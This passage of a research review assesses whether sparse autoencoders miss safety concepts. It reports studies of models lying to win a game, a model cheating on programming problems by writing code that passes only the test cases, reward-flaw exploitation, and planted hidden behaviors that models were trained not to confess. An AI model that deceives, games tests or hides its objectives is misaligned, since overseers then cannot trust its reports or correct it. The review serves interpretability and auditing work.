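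Boosting helps more in that case because the earlier SAEs remove much of the error from common concepts, so later ones reduce different errors. In examples from Gadgil and colleagues, the first SAE for Pythia-160M had a latent for programming words in general, while the last had one for terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". But each stage still minimizes an average over the same tokens. In the example with the split feature, if the first SAE had not already made the split, training the second would also favor it over the rare concept, which could then be learned only at a later stage.

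The gains in concept detection were small. When one latent was used to distinguish positive from negative reviews, the large SAE was 60.0 percent accurate, bagging 63.1 percent and boosting 62.4 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. The other tasks (programming languages, news topics and European languages) also used common concepts, so the results don't show whether pooling helps with rare ones.

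Bagging and boosting both take about eight times as much compute to train as one of the smaller SAEs, and boosting can't run its stages in parallel. Bagging also produces many near copies of the same feature. In a test that tried to remove gender from a classifier by deleting 20 latents, bagging did worse than the single large SAE on all four pairs of professions, probably because copies of the deleted latents remained. Boosting did best on all four. Someone searching a pooled dictionary for a rare concept also has eight times as many latents to check, with no indication of which one to look for.

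## Whether safety-relevant features are systematically missed

Some concepts that matter for safety, such as deception, may be too rare in the training text to get their own latents. But a search for a concept's latent can also fail for other reasons, and in most of those cases the dictionary still contains the information about the concept.

### Five ways to miss a concept

A team that finds no latent for a concept could be in any of these situations:

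| What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|
| **Absent:** no combination of latents carries the concept | A linear probe detects it in the activations, but not in the latents or the reconstruction |
| **Spread:** many latents each carry part of it | A probe on all the latents detects it, but no single latent does |
| **Absorbed:** a general latent exists, but specific ones have taken over some cases | The general latent always misses the same kinds of example, and the latents that fire there write part of its direction |
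| **Mislabeled:** the latent's description doesn't match what it detects | Ranking latents by how well they separate labeled examples gives different results from searching their labels |
| **Silent in new contexts:** the latent works on one kind of text only | The latent misses examples in other text where a probe still finds the concept |

All five tests need labeled examples, and the natural first step is to train a linear probe on the activations. If the probe fails, the layer may contain nothing for the SAE to learn.

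Absent and spread concepts are easy to confuse. A linear probe with weights $w$ on the reconstruction computes

$$w \cdot \hat{h} = (W_{dec}^{\top} w) \cdot z + w \cdot b_{dec},$$

which is also a linear probe on the latents. Any concept that a linear probe can read from the reconstruction must therefore be present in the latents, however many it takes. The reverse isn't true, because two latents could fire on different concepts and write the same direction. A concept missing from the reconstruction might still be readable from the latents, so a strict test for absence checks both.

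### Google DeepMind's search for harmful intent

In their 2025 research update, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user asked for help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals. In some harmless prompts, the user included harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as its word count.

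Classifiers were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new innocuous tasks. Each classifier was scored by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new prompts.

No single latent could fit even the training data, since a latent for weapons would presumably fire both on a request to build one and on a request to count the words in the same text. Five latents together closed most of the gap, and about 20 fit the training data. But these small sets did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected a few interpretable latents to be less sensitive to accidental cues than a probe that could use everything.

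Part of the shortfall comes from the training text. The original Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations, but on pre-training text formatted as user messages, with no replies from the model. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap between these SAEs and the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the probe. Training from scratch on chats did about as well as this shorter fine-tuning.

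The researchers also tested whether harmful intent lacked a latent because it was rare in the training text or because too few latents were free to learn it. In one variation, they added the classifier's training prompts to the SAE's training text, repeating them different numbers of times. In another, they reset some latents at random, in case the existing ones were too specialized in other features to change. Neither change made a significant difference on the new prompts. If rarity had been the only problem, adding examples should have helped. However, the team suspected its measurements were noisy, so it could have missed a modest effect.

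The reconstructions also lost some of the information. On the new prompts, a linear probe trained on reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than one trained on activations, or 0.039 lower with the chat-trained SAEs. The probe trained on activations misranked about one pair of prompts in 1,000, while the probe trained on reconstructions misranked about one in 20, or one in 25 with the chat-trained SAEs. On prompts like those in the training set, the gap in scores was below 0.003. The concept was therefore mostly spread over several latents, with a smaller part lost from the reconstruction.

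Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few more basic concepts.
- The SAE may have learned those basic concepts imprecisely.
- The dictionary may lack some of them.
- It may represent accidental cues just as cleanly as the real signal.

They suspect a mixture. In an online discussion of the results, Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether an SAE has found the right concepts. Even with a perfect dictionary, he argued, a classifier that uses only a few latents might generalize no better than a linear probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implies a failure to find the right concepts. Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have learned the model's own concept of harmful intent, which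 could differ slightly from the benchmark's. Testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as a later refusal, would help check this.

Marks's objection weakens the result for small sets of latents, but it doesn't explain why the reconstructions lost signal. The probe on reconstructions could use information from every latent, and a complete dictionary would have preserved the signal.

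### Probing with scarce or shifted data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. For their main results, they used Gemma 2 9B and JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, which were trained on general text, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs. For each task, they trained a classifier on the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them.

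Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a set of five conventional methods, including a linear probe, would improve test scores. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

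The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data was poor. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples and, in a separate test, reduced one class to as little as 5 percent of the data. The SAE classifiers did not improve the average score in either case. The classifiers also had no meaningful advantage over a linear probe when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.

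On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, the SAE classifiers often generalized worse than linear probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" after the researchers changed the language of the text. The dictionary had a latent labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms, and using it alone scored 0.024 higher than using eight latents. The dictionary had therefore captured the concept, but the selection method had added seven latents that lowered the score. For recognizing politicians, however, the researchers concluded that all eight latents were necessary.

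SAEs with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, while width made little difference. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that many public SAEs have an L0 that is too low, although a higher L0 also preserves more information of every kind.

These experiments limited the number of labeled examples available to the classifier, not how often the concept appeared in the SAE's training text. A researcher might have only ten labeled examples of a concept that appears millions of times in web text. The results therefore address the common practical problem of having few labels, but they don't test whether SAEs miss rare concepts.

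### Answerability and transfer between domains

A latent can also work well in the domain where researchers found it and fail elsewhere. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that distinguish questions a model can answer from those it can't. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2's chat model. These SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on the same text as DeepMind's original SAEs for harmful intent.

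The latents were selected using 2,000 questions about short passages, where some passages didn't contain the answer. The same latents were then tested on other kinds of question. In one test, the model had to complete an equation that might contain an undefined variable. In another, it had to give the age of a person who was either a celebrity or unknown.

On the passages, the best latents were about 80 percent accurate and a linear probe was about 90 percent accurate. Both transferred unevenly to other domains. At layer 31, the probe and several latents did well on equations. A few latents did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Combining latents improved accuracy on the passages but did not beat the best single latent in other domains.

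At layer 20, the latents chosen using passages did poorly on celebrities. When Heindrich and colleagues searched again with examples from each domain, they found good latents for celebrities, equations and yes-or-no questions. The dictionary already contained these latents, but the search on passages had selected others.

The linear probe's failures suggest that the model may have no general concept of answerability, only separate concepts such as knowing a celebrity or noticing an undefined variable. An SAE with a latent for each of these would then represent the model accurately, and the researchers would have been looking for a concept the model lacks.

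Heindrich and colleagues also tried some SAEs for Llama 3 and found no answerability latents. But their standard search had missed useful latents in Gemma, so its failure on Llama is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent answerability.

### Labels for deception

A latent that detects text about lying may not fire when the model itself lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested 38 language models in a game where lying about their team helped them win, and all of them lied at least once. In Gemma Scope SAEs, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not fire during most of the lies. Only one related latent, labeled for secrecy, fired reliably.

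They also tried to control Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents whose labels mentioned deception or related ideas. The model kept lying whether they turned the latents up or down. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they used it on latents for the fruit.

Mislabeling could explain these results, but the study didn't include a linear probe, so we don't know whether the activations distinguish the model's lies in the game from honest answers. The samples were also small, at 2 to 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

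A second experiment compared latent activations on 149 prompts about insider trading without using labels. The overall pattern of activations separated cases where the model made an illegal trade from those where it refused, but the latents that differed most had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These differences could reflect format or subject matter as easily as dishonesty.

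Other comparisons suggest that SAE latents, taken together, preserve information about deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that on Gemma 2 27B, classifiers using SAE latents generally detected deception as well as, or slightly less well than, classifiers using the original activations. The SAE-based classifiers did better in some tests where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals. That SAE therefore probably doesn't miss deception entirely, but the results don't show that any single latent isolates it.

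*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few latents that were active under truthful instructions and nearly inactive under deceptive ones, or the reverse. This is more encouraging for individual latents, but they could be responding to the different wording of the instructions rather than to deception by the model.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

The best evidence that SAEs can find safety-relevant features comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice. These models also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and the researchers looked for latents that could explain why.

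They used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents and $k = 64$. It had trained on 136 billion tokens of pre-training text, with activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. The search had four steps:

1. Run the SAE on the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that elicit malicious answers.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
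3. Add each latent's direction to the original model and subtract it from the fine-tuned ones, then measure the change in malicious answers.
4. Interpret the latents with the strongest effects.

The strongest latent, "toxic persona", fired most on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Several of the other strongest latents concerned sarcasm.

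The toxic persona latent could also give an early warning. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while malicious answers began to appear when between 25 and 75 percent was bad. On its own, the latent separated jailbreaks that assign the model a new character from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96. Single latents failed to detect harmful intent, but that is a much broader concept than this type of jailbreak.

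This SAE was trained on general text and base-model activations, with a strict limit on active latents, all of which might be expected to hide safety features. It still found a useful one, probably because villains and abusive speech are common in pre-training text. A concept can therefore matter for safety without being rare. In the feature drift study, base SAEs also captured a working part of refusal, but only through a combination of latents.

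Knowing the harmful behavior in advance made the search easier. To measure this, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, but two of the ten strongest latents fell outside the top 1,000. Someone reading the first 100 labels might have noticed the problem, but the later steps still relied on prompts that elicited the known behavior.

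Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively straightforward audit because the behavior was easy to reproduce and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. The toxic persona latent also doesn't detect every kind of harmful answer. It was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, though some of those models gave answers graded as misaligned. The researchers attribute many of those answers to incoherence, but low activation of the latent is still not enough to rule out misalignment.

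### Audits of models with planted behaviors

Planted behaviors are a useful check because researchers know what an investigation should find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. In the main tests, which used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, the agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

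With chat alone, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. An SAE tool gave little benefit overall, but it helped with one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. The SAE showed latents related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask the right questions. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

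The SAE averaged 121 active latents per token at layer 50. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained it on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chat corpus used in the refusal study. Training on chat text alone was therefore not enough to make the SAE useful across these audits.

The dictionary may still have contained the relevant features. The SAE tool collected activations from 50 generic prompts, which could easily fail to trigger a specialized behavior. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. Neither the SAE nor any other tool that used the model's internals helped the agent discover this.

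In another case, the agent didn't use a good clue from the SAE. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

A latent can also be missing because the developer removed it before release. Goodfire deleted about 3.5 percent of the features in its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and about 30 percent in its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. These included dead latents and features that Goodfire considered harmful, and most of the harmful ones related to graphic descriptions of crime. A search for such a concept might therefore fail because Goodfire deleted the feature, even though the SAE had learned it.

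Sheshadri and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward signal. Marks, who worked on that exercise, later said that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. The teams' success is therefore only weak evidence that such audits need SAEs.

### From "no latent found" to "not represented"

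Suppose a team searches a dictionary for deception, finds no suitable latent and concludes that the model doesn't represent deception. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. If the model represents deception, the activations that the team examined contain it.
2. If those activations contain it, the dictionary has a latent for it.
3. If such a latent exists, it fires on the team's examples.
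4. If it fires, the team recognizes it.

The first premise fails if the team looks at the wrong layer or never triggers the behavior. In the answerability study, detection on equations was much worse at layer 20 than at layer 31. The model that praised Anthropic researchers might have shown nothing unusual on generic prompts.

The harmful-intent study gives the clearest evidence against the second premise. A linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, but no single latent did. The refusal study found a similar problem in an SAE trained on the Pile.

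The third premise fails when a latent covers only one domain, as some of the answerability latents did. The fourth premise can fail even with a good dictionary. Heindrich and colleagues' first search selected the wrong latents, and the agent in *AuditBench* saw a relevant latent but did not identify it as important.

The weight of an unsuccessful search depends on how often the same search would succeed if the model did represent the concept. Let $p$ be the team's initial probability that it does, and let $s$ be the search's success rate in that case. Assuming no false positives, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

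$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

If each of the four premises has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the search's success rate is $s = 0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. A team that started with a 50 percent probability that the feature was present should still put it at about 37 percent after the search finds nothing. The search would need a success rate of about 95 percent to bring that probability below 5 percent.

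Tests on planted behaviors can be used to estimate $s$. In the AI regulation case, where the SAE tool helped, the agent succeeded half the time. With $s = 0.5$, an unsuccessful run would lower a 50 percent initial probability that the behavior is present only to 33 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberate, narrow fine-tuning may leave changes that are easier to find, so the success rate could be lower for behaviors that arise during ordinary training.

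A linear probe can test the conclusion more directly, but only if the team has suitable examples, which Marks notes may be difficult to collect in some cases. A model's answers might depend on its own estimate of what is correct or on its prediction of what a person would think is correct, and these will often be the same. A probe trained only on cases where they agree could have learned either one. An SAE might separate the two without labels, so the strong results for linear probes don't make SAEs redundant.

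### What would make the misses systematic

These studies don't show that SAEs systematically miss safety concepts in the sense of doing worse on them than on other concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers also fell short of conventional methods on a wide range of everyday tasks. A fair test would compare safety concepts with ordinary ones that are equally common and equally strong in the activations.

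Another meaning is that the usual design choices repeatedly hide the same concepts. There is some support for this in the effect of training text, since chats improved the detection of both refusal and harmful intent. But the results vary too much between concepts to support a general rule:

| Concept | Activations | Sparsity rule | Training text | Result for single latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
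| Refusal | Qwen chat model | L1 | The Pile | No close match |
| Refusal | Qwen chat model | L1 | Chats | Much closer match |
| Harmful intent | Gemma 2 chat model | JumpReLU | Pre-training text as user messages | Poor detection |
| Harmful intent | Gemma 2 chat model | JumpReLU | Additional training on chats | Better, but below a linear probe |
| Answerability | Gemma 2 chat model | JumpReLU | Pre-training text as user messages | Good in some domains |
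| Toxic persona | GPT-4o base model | TopK | Pre-training text | Strong effect on behavior |

The broader claim that rare safety concepts lack latents is still an inference from the frequency threshold Templeton and colleagues found for named things such as chemical elements. None of the studies in the table measured how often a safety concept is active in the model on the SAE's training text, so we can't say whether any safety concept falls below that threshold. Harmful intent might lack a good latent because it is rare, because it combines several concepts or because its boundaries depend on human judgment.

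None of these studies varied architecture, training text and seed together for a rare safety concept. The refusal study changed the text and the model but used one SAE per condition. Smith and colleagues changed the text and several training details, but their harmful-intent results come from one family of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested two architectures, but on different language models.

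The success of the search in GPT-4o is equally hard to attribute to one choice. Its dictionary was about 16 times as wide as the one in the answerability study, and the two studies also used different models and sparsity rules. Any of these differences could explain why the toxic persona had a clear latent, but so could the many villains in pre-training text.
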